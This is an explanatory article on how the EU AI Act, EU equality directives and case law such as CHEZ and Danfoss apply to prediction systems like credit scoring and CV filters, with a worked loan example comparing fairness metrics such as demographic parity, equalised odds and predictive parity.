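# Transparency, non-discrimination and bias correction for prediction systems under the EU AI Act

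## How the AI Act applies to prediction systems

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its provisions start to apply in stages until August 2028. Apart from its bans, the Act's strictest duties apply to systems that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Many of these are prediction systems, meaning software that learns from past cases to give a person a score, class or forecast that is used to make a decision. Banks use them to decide who gets a loan, employers to choose whom to interview, and welfare offices to pick which claims to investigate. Such a system can treat women, older people or ethnic minorities worse than others even if nobody intended it to. The Act addresses that risk alongside older EU laws on equality and data protection.

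### From past records to a decision

For example, a bank wants a model to help it decide on loan applications from 600 men and 400 women. It starts with records of earlier borrowers' income, jobs, debts and payment history, and whether each borrower repaid. Someone at the bank has to choose what counts as "repaid" (for example, no default within two years), because the model will predict that outcome. A training program then searches for the formula that best fits the recorded outcomes. The finished model turns each new application into a score, which the bank reads as an estimated probability of repayment. The bank compares the score with a cutoff, and either the software issues the decision or a loan officer makes it after seeing the score.

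The cutoff is a business choice. If a lender earns *g* on a repaid loan and loses *l* on a default, a loan to someone who repays with probability *p* brings in *pg* − (1 − *p*)*l* on average. This is positive only when *p* exceeds *l*/(*g* + *l*). A lender that loses four euros on a default for every euro it earns on a repaid loan would set its cutoff at 0.8 or higher.

Bias can enter at each step. The bank knows the repayment history only of people to whom it lent, so if loan officers used to turn away many women, the records include few women, mostly those the officers thought exceptionally safe. The chosen outcome can also be skewed. If a welfare office trains a model on detected fraud, the data partly reflect where inspectors used to look. Leaving sex out of the inputs may not prevent bias, because part-time work or a career break can act as a proxy, an input that carries information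 about a protected characteristic without naming it. Training usually minimises the average error over all records, so the model may fit a pattern in the larger group and miss a different one in the smaller group. A single cutoff may produce a much higher refusal rate for one group than for another. Loan officers may also overrule the model more readily for some applicants than for others, or stop overruling it altogether.

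The bank's decisions also become records for the next round of training, and an applicant it refuses never gets the chance to show that she would have repaid. The EU legislators considered such loops in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the AI Act in July 2026. They also recognised that bias can come from the organisation using a system as well as from its developer. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples of the harm in welfare, where a faulty system may wrongly find someone ineligible, single them out for inspections or move them down the queue.

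### Providers, deployers and product law

EU law regulates AI systems much as it regulates lifts or medical devices. The maker has to show that the product meets requirements before selling it, technical standards specify the details, and market surveillance authorities can order corrections and impose penalties. The duties therefore apply to a system and its intended purpose, and they begin before the system has scored anyone. Whether a bank wrongly refused a loan to a particular woman is mainly a matter for equality law.

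The software must first be an AI system as the Act defines it, meaning that it infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. A trained loan model meets this definition, but a form that uses a hand-written rule to reject every applicant under 18 does not.

Most of the duties fall on the provider, which is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer is whoever uses the system under its own authority. A bank that builds a loan model for its own use is both, while one that buys the model is only a deployer and has fewer duties. If a credit agency runs the model and passes the scores to lenders, the European Commission regards the agency as the deployer, and the system remains high-risk even though another firm decides on the loan.

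Under Article 25, a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. An employer that uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants could be changing its purpose in this way. Since the Omnibus, the original provider must then supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and give access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

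### Risk tiers and the bans on prediction

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview page sets out four tiers of risk: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. Limited-risk systems mainly carry disclosure duties, such as telling people they are talking to a chatbot, and minimal-risk systems carry almost none. The unacceptable tier consists of nine banned practices. Eight of these have been illegal since February 2025, and two of those eight directly concern prediction.

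Article 5(1)(c) bans social scoring, which means evaluating people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics and then treating them badly because of their score. The ban applies to both public bodies and private firms. It covers bad treatment in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from, and bad treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour. A bank that scores applicants on their repayment history would normally fall outside the ban, because the data is related to the lending decision. A welfare office that cut benefits because of unrelated behaviour online would be much more likely to fall under it.

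Article 5(1)(d) bans predicting whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. Police may still use a system to support a human assessment that is already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. Tools that estimate the risk of reoffending, but not solely from a profile, are classed as high-risk rather than banned.

The difference between a banned system and a high-risk one can be small. One of the European Commission's high-risk examples is a scoring system for social housing or unemployment benefits that uses demographic, behavioural and financial data to predict fraud or long-term dependency, provided it does not amount to social scoring, which the Act bans. The use of a high-risk system must still comply with data protection, equality and other law, so the classification alone does not make it lawful.

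### The high-risk test

An AI system can be high-risk under Article 6 in two ways. First, it can be a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or be such a product itself, if the product needs a third-party safety check. Second, it can have a use listed in Annex III, which is the usual route for systems that score people. The annex covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Only the uses it names within these areas are high-risk, though the Commission can amend the list by delegated act.

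Whether a system is high-risk depends first on its intended purpose, which the authorities determine from the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The European Commission points out in the general part of its guidelines that excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing promotes them. At this stage, a provider also cannot take a system off the high-risk list by adding a person who signs off the result, because the Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems anyway.

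If the purpose is on the list, the provider can turn to the exceptions in Article 6(3). They cover a system that

- performs a narrow procedural task, such as spotting duplicate files;
- improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review;
- does preparatory work for an assessment, such as indexing documents.

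Meeting one of these conditions is sufficient, regardless of how much harm the system might do. The European Commission nevertheless wants the conditions read narrowly, so that they cover only systems that do not materially influence the outcome of the decision. The provider makes this assessment itself, documents it and enters the system in an EU database. A market surveillance authority can later disagree, and can fine a provider that misclassified a system to escape the rules.

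A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, because none of the exceptions applies to it. Profiling, as defined in the GDPR (the EU's general data protection law) and used in the Act, means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their work performance, economic situation, health, reliability or behaviour. Grouping people by age, sex or height is not necessarily profiling if no prediction or judgement follows.

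This last rule decides nearly all cases involving prediction systems. A model that uses personal data to predict whether an applicant will repay, perform well or commit fraud makes the kind of evaluation the definition covers. If its purpose is listed in Annex III, it can almost never qualify for the exceptions, which matter mainly for tools used alongside the prediction model.

### A credit score, a CV filter and a filing tool

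The bank's loan model falls under point 5(b) of Annex III, which covers systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score. Because the model profiles applicants, it is high-risk even if a loan officer makes the final decision.

The European Commission reads point 5(b) as limited to essential services, which include ordinary loans, mortgages, overdrafts and bank accounts but not travel loans, premium credit cards or margin trading. Point 5(b) contains no such limit; the Commission derives it from Recital 58, and the heading of point 5 also refers to essential services. A provider who relies on the limit must show that its system serves only non-essential products, and a system that serves both kinds is high-risk. Point 5(b) also does not cover the scoring of companies. It does not cover a separate pricing model either, even one that uses the credit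 score as an input, but it does cover a system that scores and prices in one process. On this reading, a stand-alone pricing model that offers women worse interest rates would be subject to none of the high-risk duties, though equality law would still apply.

The Act treats fraud detection even less consistently. Point 5(b) expressly exempts systems that detect financial fraud, but point 5(a), on public benefits, has no such exemption. The Commission classes as high-risk a tool that flags sickness-benefit claims for investigation. Although a case handler takes over after the flag, the Commission reasons that the flag alone can lead to delay, suspension or refusal.

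A CV filter falls under point 4(a), on recruitment. The Commission's main example is a tool that compares CVs with a job description or with earlier hiring data and produces a "top 5" or a label such as "low fit". Recruiters can override the tool, but its ranking is their primary input, and it could rank women or candidates with disabilities lower. A tool is covered if it appreciably influences the process, for instance by drawing up the shortlist, even if it doesn't determine who gets the job.

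The Commission's draft exempts a tool from the high-risk category if it only recognises the information in each CV and puts it in a database that recruiters can search. The draft calls this a narrow procedural task but cites the letter for preparatory tasks. The Commission's overview page also lists "CV-sorting software" as a high-risk example, so the word "sorting" does not settle whether a tool is exempt. A tool can sort CVs by degree or file type under the exemption, but not by merit. The exemption no longer applies if the tool starts to score documents or forms part of a larger system whose combined output influences the decision, so splitting a CV filter into separate modules does not keep it out of the high-risk category.

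The same distinction applies to tools for finding bias. The Commission exempts a system that uses anonymised data to look for bias in past hiring decisions, but not one that looks for deviations by evaluating recruiters' personal characteristics, because that is profiling.

All these examples come from draft guidelines. The Act required the guidelines by 2 February 2026, according to *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, an article in the legal newsletter datalawgy. The European Commission published the draft on 19 May. According to *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, the consultation ran until 23 July and the Commission promised a final text by the end of the year. There was no report of its adoption by early December 2026. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the Court of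 Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### The timetable and the grace period

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for products. The Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. The European Parliament and Council attribute the delay to late technical standards and guidance and the slow appointment of national authorities, which would have raised compliance costs beyond what keeping the original date could justify. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, records two missed deadlines for the standards in 2025 alone.

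Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market before a cut-off date only if the system's design changes significantly after that date. The Commission's draft guidelines, which predate the Omnibus, give the date as 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council describe the grace period as covering systems on the market before the relevant provisions apply, which for a loan model points to 2 December 2027. They also clarify that the period applies to a type and model, not to each copy. If a vendor lawfully sells one copy of a credit-scoring product before the cut-off, it can keep selling that product after that date without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030, but there is no final deadline for those used by private lenders and employers.

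Whether an old system stays exempt depends largely on what counts as a significant change. Recital 177 of the Act equates this in substance with a "substantial modification", roughly a change that the provider did not plan for in the initial conformity assessment and that affects compliance or purpose. An old model never went through such an assessment, so it is hard to tell whether routine retraining counts. The rule may also discourage bias correction, because a bank that rebuilds its model to narrow a gap between men and women could lose an exemption it would keep by leaving the gap alone. The bans in Article 5 and other EU law apply to old systems regardless.

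### No definition of bias or fairness

Article 3 of the Act defines dozens of terms, but not "bias" or "fairness". Recital 27 comes closest, repeating a non-binding ethical principle of "diversity, non-discrimination and fairness". The Act also contains no single duty to make equitable decisions. The relevant requirements are spread across Article 10 on data and bias, Articles 13 and 14 on information and human oversight, Article 15 on accuracy and feedback loops, Article 27 on assessing the impact on fundamental rights, and Article 86 on explaining individual decisions. Article 10 identifies the relevant biases by their likely effects, which are harm to health and safety, damage to fundamental rights, or discrimination that EU law prohibits. Those prohibitions come from treaties, directives and case law, most of them older than the Act.

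## EU equality law before the AI Act

Article 10 of the AI Act refers to prohibitions of discrimination, the highest-ranking of which is Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Charter has the same legal rank as the EU treaties. Article 21 prohibits discrimination on "any ground such as" sex, race, ethnic or social origin, religion, disability, age, sexual orientation, language, property or birth. The words "such as" leave the list open, although Meding (2025) reads it as closed in *It's complicated*. Article 52 of the Charter permits proportionate limits on the right.

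The Charter mainly binds public bodies. A welfare office has to respect it when applying EU law, but lawyers dispute how far it binds a private bank. Meding notes that the Court of Justice has accepted that the Charter can have effects between private parties where EU legislation expresses a general principle such as non-discrimination. In most claims against a lender or an employer, the equality directives matter more. These are EU laws that each member state has to turn into national law.

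### Protected grounds by field

*Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) lists four main equality directives. The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000), on racial and ethnic origin, has the broadest reach. Directive 2000/78 covers religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, but only at work. Directive 2006/54 covers sex discrimination at work, and Directive 2004/113 covers it in goods and services. Capellà i Ricart (2025), in *Equality insights in the development of fairer high-risk AI systems*, also lists the older Directive 79/7, on equal treatment of men and women in social security.

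| Field | Racial or ethnic origin | Sex | Religion or belief, disability, age, sexual orientation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work and vocational training | 2000/43 | 2006/54 | 2000/78 |
| State social security | 2000/43 | 79/7 | no directive |
| Other education | 2000/43 | no directive | no directive |
| Goods and services, including loans and housing | 2000/43 | 2004/113 | no directive |

The equality directives therefore prohibit discrimination on every ground in the table when a model filters CVs, but on only two of them when it assesses loan applications. If a bank's model gives lower scores to all applicants over 60, a refused applicant cannot rely on Directive 2000/78, because it covers only employment and occupation. The new Consumer Credit Directive, (EU) 2023/2225, narrows this gap, though it does not cover mortgages. Since 20 November 2026, member states have had to forbid credit conditions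 that discriminate on any ground in Article 21 of the Charter, but lenders may still offer different conditions for objective reasons. National law may also go further than the equality directives, which set minimum requirements.

A smaller gap is that Directive 2000/43 does not cover differences of treatment based on nationality, which matters for welfare and migration systems that use citizenship as an input. Another is that Directive 2004/113 does not apply to the content of media or advertising, according to the European Parliament's summary of the directive, *Equal treatment between women and men*. These gaps do not carry over fully into the AI Act, because Article 10 also requires providers to look for biases that damage fundamental rights, and the Charter's ban on age discrimination is not limited to work.

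### Direct and indirect discrimination

Under Directive 2000/43, direct discrimination occurs when a person is treated worse on a protected ground than someone else in a comparable situation is, has been or would be treated. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice would put people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless a legitimate aim objectively justifies it and the means of achieving that aim are appropriate and necessary. The other directives use nearly the same definitions.

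A bank discriminates directly if it feeds applicants' sex into its model and refuses some women as a result, even if nobody at the bank intended to. US law on "disparate treatment" requires discriminatory intent, but direct discrimination in the EU requires no moral wrongdoing, as *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* explains.

There is no general defence for direct discrimination. The directives list a few exceptions, such as a characteristic that is a genuine requirement of a job, or positive action to make up for past disadvantage. Age is the main special case, because Directive 2000/78 permits an employer to treat people differently by age if this is a proportionate way to reach a legitimate aim. A bank that treats women worse because they are women cannot defend itself by showing that this makes its model more accurate. Accuracy can form part of a justification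 if a court finds that the discrimination is indirect.

### An indirect discrimination claim against the loan model

Suppose the bank deletes sex from its data before training. The model gives lower scores for part-time work and career breaks, and it approves a smaller share of the 400 women than of the 600 men. One of the refused women sues under the national law that implements Directive 2004/113.

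The fullest guidance on such a claim comes from the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria AD v Komisia za zashtita ot diskriminatsia* (2015), usually called CHEZ. A Bulgarian electricity company had placed the meters in a mainly Roma district six to seven metres up on pylons, supposedly to stop tampering, while elsewhere it placed them at 1.70 metres, where customers could read them. A shopkeeper in the district complained that she could not check her bills. The case concerned ethnic origin, but the same concepts apply to sex discrimination.

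The claimant first has to identify an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice. The Court held that it need only look neutral at first glance, that is, rest on factors "different from and not equivalent to" the protected characteristic. Part-time work meets this description, as does the bank's practice of refusing everyone below the cutoff. A claimant who doesn't know what the model does with each input can challenge that practice more easily than the use of a particular input.

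She then needs a comparison group. When the Court considered direct discrimination in CHEZ, it treated as comparable all final consumers who got their electricity from the same distributor in an urban area. The natural equivalent here is all 1,000 people who applied for the loan. The bank might reply that only applicants with similar incomes and job histories are comparable. The choice of group can decide the case. If women earn less partly because they work part-time, comparing only people with equal incomes hides some of the disadvantage. Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, warn that holding such a variable constant can mask a disparity if the variable is a proxy.

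The next requirement is a particular disadvantage, which does not have to be serious or obvious. The Court asked only whether the practice disadvantages people with the characteristic in particular, for instance because it affects them "in considerably greater proportions". It also rejected a Bulgarian rule that recognised a disadvantage only where a practice had harmed someone's rights or legitimate interests. The disadvantage need not have happened yet, since the definition covers a practice that *would* disadvantage a group. As Grazioso and colleagues observe, a bank can therefore assess the risk before it uses the model.

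If these facts are enough to presume discrimination, the burden of proof moves to the bank. A gap in approval rates can shift the burden, even though it is not discrimination in itself. The bank can then dispute the figures or justify the practice.

A justification first needs a legitimate aim. Avoiding defaults would very probably qualify, since the Court accepted fraud prevention and a safe electricity supply as legitimate aims in CHEZ. However, the company also had to prove that tampering had occurred and that a major risk remained many years later, and could not simply call this "common knowledge". By the same logic, the bank would need evidence that part-time work predicts default among its current applicants, not just a general belief that part-timers are risky.

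The means must also be appropriate and necessary. They are appropriate if they help to achieve the aim, and necessary if no less harmful method would achieve it. Bulgaria's equality commission argued that other electricity companies had lowered their meters and found different ways to stop tampering. In the bank's case, a second model that predicts repayment about as well and refuses fewer women would be evidence against the bank. Even without an alternative, the court has to weigh the harm against the aim. The Court of Justice thought the high meters would probably fail this test, because they were stigmatising and most residents had done nothing wrong, but it left the final assessment to the Bulgarian court.

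In CHEZ, the Court also held that the law protected the shopkeeper, who said that she was not Roma, because she suffered the same treatment as her Roma neighbours. A non-Roma applicant whose postcode lowers her credit score could make the same argument. The Court added that the practice would be direct discrimination if the company had introduced or kept it for reasons related to the residents' ethnic origin. Relevant evidence included that the company used the practice only in Roma districts and had earlier claimed that Roma committed most of the tampering. If a fraud model treats a whole neighbourhood as suspect, its owner could similarly have to explain why it chose neighbourhood as an input and kept it.

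### Proof when the decision is opaque

The claim above assumes that the woman knows the approval rates for men and women. Usually only the bank could know them, and it may not have recorded applicants' sex.

The Court considered opaque decisions in a 1989 Danish pay case. According to the Czech government office's (Úřad vlády ČR) case summary, *Handels- og Kontorfunktionaerernes Forbund i Danmark v Dansk Arbejdsgiverforening for Danfoss*, Danfoss paid individual supplements for mobility, training and seniority. A union acting for two female employees showed that men in their wage groups earned more on average, but the women could not tell why any particular man earned more. The Court held that if a pay system is "totally lacking in transparency" and a woman shows that women's average pay is lower than men's across a relatively large number of employees, the employer must prove that the system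 does not discriminate.

The Court then assessed each criterion. The employer could justify "mobility" in the sense of willingness to work variable hours in different places by showing that this mattered for the specific tasks. It could not justify the criterion if "mobility" meant the quality of the work, because the Court found it inconceivable that women's work should generally be worse. The employer also had to show that training mattered for the tasks, but length of service needed no special justification because it goes with experience. A bank could face a similar review of its model's inputs, although each input may not have a clear meaning in a model that combines hundreds of them.

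In *Galina Meister v Speech Design Carrier Systems GmbH* (2012), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of a Russian-born engineer who had applied twice for a job as a software developer. The company rejected her both times without an interview or a reason, and she suspected discrimination by sex, age and ethnic origin. The Court held that EU equality law gave her no right to find out whether the company had hired someone else. But a national court can treat an employer's refusal to give any information as one of the facts from which it presumes discrimination. It can also consider that the employer did not dispute her qualifications and still did not invite her to an interview.

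Danfoss is more useful than Meister against an opaque loan model, but only for a claimant who already has figures for a large group, as the Danish union did. A lone applicant without such figures can still rely on Meister, but her argument is weaker because a company's refusal to disclose information is only one factor among several, and a company that discloses a little may avoid the inference of discrimination. Equality law alone therefore does not make a prediction system open to inspection, and applicants have to look to data protection law and the AI Act for rights to information.

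### Why there is no fixed threshold

The Court of Justice has never set a percentage at which a gap between groups becomes a particular disadvantage. One reason is that it interprets EU law, while national courts assess the facts. Directive 2000/43 also leaves it to national rules whether statistics can be used to prove indirect discrimination.

The meaning of a gap also depends on the data behind it. The case note *Discrimination* summarises Enderby, a British equal-pay case of 1993 in which the Court told national courts to check whether the statistics cover enough people, whether they show something purely accidental or short-term, and whether they appear significant in general.

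A fixed cutoff handles such questions badly. Under the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb from US employment law, each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. If a bank approves 90% of men and seven out of ten women, the ratio is 78% and the bank fails the test. Approving one more woman would raise the ratio to 89%. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) argues that fixed thresholds produce false alarms in small groups, such as these ten women, and miss real disparities in large ones.

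Because of this flexibility, developers cannot tell in advance exactly how large a gap a court would accept. A company can use a numerical limit as an internal warning, but meeting it gives no legal protection, and two national courts could judge the same figures differently.

### When a proxy amounts to direct discrimination

Most writers treat discrimination through proxies as indirect discrimination. The usual reason, given by Grazioso and colleagues, is that algorithms typically discriminate through other variables rather than by using the protected characteristic openly. In *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2022), however, Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth argue that a narrow focus on indirect discrimination is legally flawed, and that some common forms of algorithmic bias may be direct discrimination.

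Their argument relies on the fact that direct discrimination doesn't require intent. If the protected characteristic is the ground for the treatment, it doesn't matter that the decision-maker called it something else. In the Dutch case Dekker, the Court held that an employer who refused to hire a woman because she was pregnant had discriminated directly on grounds of sex, since pregnancy is inextricably linked to sex. *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (2024) gives a British example, in which a rule based on the statutory retirement age was direct sex discrimination because that age differed for men and women. CHEZ also supports the argument, because under its definition of "apparently neutral", a factor "equivalent to" the protected characteristic is not neutral.

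*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a two-part test. The model must contain a criterion that is inextricably linked to the characteristic (proxy capacity), and it must apply that criterion so that someone is treated less favourably (proxy use). The second part is needed because data often contain information that a model ignores. For example, a face recognition dataset may reveal skin colour, but a system trained on it does not necessarily use skin colour to treat anyone less favourably.

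If the loan model lowers the score of applicants who have received maternity pay, it probably meets both parts of the test. Part-time work is different, because many men work part-time and many women don't. It is harder to judge a model that uses a combination of ordinary inputs, such as occupation, shopping habits and working hours, that together identify an applicant's sex almost perfectly. The developers may not know that the model uses it. Weerts and colleagues intend their test to find warning signs, and say that passing it would not clear a model of discrimination. They also concede that the Court has decided these cases intuitively and sometimes inconsistently.

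One good reply to the argument draws on Jyske Finans (2017), in which a Danish lender demanded extra identification from a car buyer born outside the EU and the European Free Trade Association. The Court held that country of birth does not by itself establish a person's ethnic origin, and found neither direct nor indirect discrimination. If country of birth is too loosely linked to ethnic origin to establish discrimination, most inputs to a credit model will be as well.

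Campbell and Smith (2022), in *Distinguishing Between Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, instead classify discrimination as direct when the decision-maker regards the person's protected characteristic as a factor in favour of the adverse treatment. A trained model does not regard anything as a reason, so a court that followed them would presumably examine the people who built or used it. Using a proxy that nobody had noticed would then normally be indirect discrimination.

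The case for finding direct discrimination is strong when only members of one group can have an input, and weak when the input is merely more common in that group. Combinations of inputs that almost perfectly identify a group fall in between, and whether their use counts as direct or indirect discrimination could matter a great deal to a lender. Weerts and colleagues give the example of a ride-hailing company whose face recognition makes more errors for some groups. If the discrimination were indirect, the company could defend the system as the only feasible way to keep passengers safe. If it were direct, the company would have almost no defence.

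### Discrimination on combined grounds

Capellà i Ricart defines intersectional discrimination as discrimination in which two or more grounds interact to produce a specific disadvantage. A bank might approve men and women at equal rates, and Roma and non-Roma applicants at equal rates, but refuse Roma women far more often than any other group. Grazioso and colleagues point out that a model can pass separate tests for each characteristic but fail badly on combinations of them.

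EU law deals with this poorly. Directive 2000/43 acknowledges in a recital that women are often victims of multiple discrimination, but its definitions refer only to racial or ethnic origin. In Parris (2016), a pension case about age and sexual orientation, the Court held that a combination of the two grounds cannot amount to discrimination under Directive 2000/78 if neither does so alone. On that reasoning, the Roma women in the example could struggle to prove their claim. However, Meding considers it an open question how far the Court recognises intersectional discrimination as a distinct form. The Pay Transparency Directive of 2023 goes further and expressly includes discrimination based on sex combined with other protected grounds, but only for pay.

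The problem is worse because the equality directives protect different characteristics in different fields. If a bank turns down an older woman, she can rely on Directive 2004/113 for sex discrimination, but no equality directive covers age discrimination in access to services. She may therefore have to compare all women with all men, even if the model mainly disadvantages women over 60. Proof is also difficult because each added characteristic leaves fewer people to compare. A bank with 400 female applicants may have only a handful who are also over 60 and from a particular ethnic minority, and a court that follows Enderby could find that group too small to show a disadvantage.

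## How unequal outcomes are measured

Showing whether a model disadvantages women requires a measure for comparing its results for women and men. Computer scientists have proposed many such measures, which can lead to conflicting conclusions about the same decisions.

The bank's loan model shows why. Suppose that 480 of the 600 male applicants and 240 of the 400 female applicants would repay. The base rate, meaning the share of a group for whom the predicted outcome is true, is then 80% for men and 60% for women. The model decides as follows:

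| | Would repay, approved | Would repay, refused | Would default, approved | Would default, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 432 | 48 | 36 | 84 |
| Women | 180 | 60 | 24 | 136 |

A real bank never has the full table. It can count its approvals at once and its defaults after a year or two, but it has to estimate how many refused applicants would have repaid.

### Comparing groups

In the formulas below, *Y* = 1 means that an applicant would repay, *Ŷ* = 1 means that the model approves the loan, and *m* and *w* stand for men and women.

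**Demographic parity** requires equal approval rates: P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *m*) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *w*). The model approves 468 men (78%) and 204 women (51%), so it misses parity by 27 percentage points. Demographic parity is the oldest of the group measures here and the easiest to check, since it doesn't depend on who would repay. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) cites computer science papers that used it from 2009 onwards.

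The main weakness of demographic parity is that it ignores whether applicants would repay. The bank could reach parity by approving 312 women, even if these were all 160 who would default and only 152 of the 240 who would repay. Hardt and colleagues note that something like this can happen without bad intent if the bank has little data on women and so predicts poorly for them. Demographic parity would also rule out a perfect model, because it would approve 80% of men and 60% of women.

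Hardt and colleagues proposed two alternatives in October 2016, using loan repayment as an example. **Equal opportunity** requires equal approval rates among those who would repay: P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = 1, *m*) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = 1, *w*). The model approves 90% of the men who would repay but only 75% of the women, so a creditworthy woman is two and a half times as likely to be refused as a creditworthy man. **Equalised odds** adds the same condition for those who would default (*Y* = 0). The model approves 30% of these men and 15% of these women, so it fails this test too. A perfect model passes both tests. Hardt and colleagues see this as an incentive for the lender to collect data that predict better for women, because it can then meet the condition at less cost.

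**Predictive parity** requires that approved applicants repay at the same rate in each group: P(*Y* = 1 | *Ŷ* = 1, *m*) = P(*Y* = 1 | *Ŷ* = 1, *w*). Here, 432 of the 468 approved men repay (92.3%), as do 180 of the 204 approved women (88.2%). The gap is only about four percentage points, so a bank that wanted its model to look fair would probably quote this measure. It could even argue that the model is too lenient towards women, since approved women default more often.

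A credit score is calibrated if applicants with the same score repay equally often, whichever group they belong to. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) notes that a calibrated score can still miss predictive parity, because the groups' scores may be distributed differently. For example, if a larger share of the approved women than of the approved men score just above a bank's cutoff, the approved women will default more often, even though the bank applied the same cutoff to everyone.

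Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for any of these measures. Grazioso and colleagues give the example of four loan applicants, two men and two women, where one man and one woman would repay. A model that approves both men and refuses both women is 50% accurate for each sex.

All these measures except demographic parity treat the recorded outcome as the truth. If the record is biased, a model can reproduce the bias and still score perfectly on them. This matters less for loan repayment than for hiring, where the recorded outcome may be a manager's opinion of past employees. Hardt and colleagues also prove that measures based only on predictions, outcomes and group membership cannot always distinguish a fair process from an unfair one, because different causes can produce identical figures.

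Ferrara adds that equal results can hide unequal treatment. A model might penalise women through one input and favour them through another, so that the effects cancel out. He proposes training a second model to predict applicants' sex from how much each input contributed to each decision. If its predictions are better than chance, the first model treats the groups differently. The test is strict, because a model that gives weight to part-time work would probably fail it even if part-time work does predict default.

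### Comparing individuals

*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) proposed **individual fairness**, which requires that similar people get similar treatment. For a loan decision, someone first has to define a distance *d*(*x*, *y*) for how much any two applicants differ in relevant ways. The model *M* must satisfy *D*(*Mx*, *My*) ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*) for every pair, where *D* measures the difference between their chances of each result. If the decision is yes or no, *D* can be the difference in the probability of approval, so two applicants at a distance of 0.05 may differ by at most five percentage points in their chance of a loan.

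A model with a sharp cutoff fails this condition if two nearly identical applicants fall on opposite sides of the cutoff, because one is certain to get the loan and the other is certain not to. To meet the condition, the bank would have to decide borderline cases partly at random.

The harder problem is choosing the distance, the measure of how similar two people are. Someone must decide, for example, whether a woman who has just returned from a career break is similar to a man with the same salary and no break. Dwork and colleagues suggest that a regulator might set the distance or a civil rights organisation might propose one, and they want it to be public and open to revision. They also prove that individual fairness guarantees demographic parity only if the two groups as a whole are close together on the chosen distance. If the distance includes income and women earn less, treating similar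 people similarly may leave much of the approval gap in place.

### Why the measures conflict

The bank might want to satisfy equalised odds and predictive parity at once. Let *p* be a group's base rate, *T* the approval rate among those who would repay and *F* the approval rate among those who would default. A share *pT* of the group then gets a loan and repays, and a share (1 − *p*)*F* gets a loan and defaults. Dividing the first by the second gives the number of good loans for every bad one:

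good loans per bad loan = *p*/(1 − *p*) × *T*/*F*

For men this is 4 × 3 = 12, which matches the 432 good loans and 36 bad ones. Equalised odds makes *T* and *F* the same for both sexes, so *T*/*F* is also the same. But *p*/(1 − *p*) is 4 for men and 1.5 for women, so the number of good loans per bad loan must differ, and so must the share of approved applicants who repay.

If the bank raised the women's rates to the men's 90% and 30%, it would approve 216 women who would repay and 48 who would not:

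| | Men | Women now | Women at the men's rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 78% | 51% | 66% |
| Approved among those who would repay | 90% | 75% | 90% |
| Approved among those who would default | 30% | 15% | 30% |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | 92.3% | 88.2% | 81.8% |

The model would now satisfy equalised odds, but the gap in predictive parity would grow from 4 to more than 10 points. The bank would still not reach demographic parity, because it would approve 66% of women and 78% of men. When *T* and *F* are each the same for both groups, the difference in approval rates is (*T* − *F*) times the difference in base rates, here 0.6 × 20 = 12 points. This difference disappears only if the base rates are equal or if the model approves good and bad borrowers equally often, which would make it useless.

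Chouldechova derived an equivalent equation and concluded that when base rates differ, a model with predictive parity cannot also have equal rates of both kinds of error. The one exception is a model that never approves anyone who would default. A model can still have both predictive parity and equal opportunity. The bank could achieve these two by approving 216 of the women who would repay and only 18 of the 160 who would default, but it would need a model that predicts women's repayment much better than the present one.

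*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a similar result for scores before a cutoff is applied. The three conditions it considered are calibration within each group, the same average score across groups for people who would repay, and the same average score across groups for people who would default. All three can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect.

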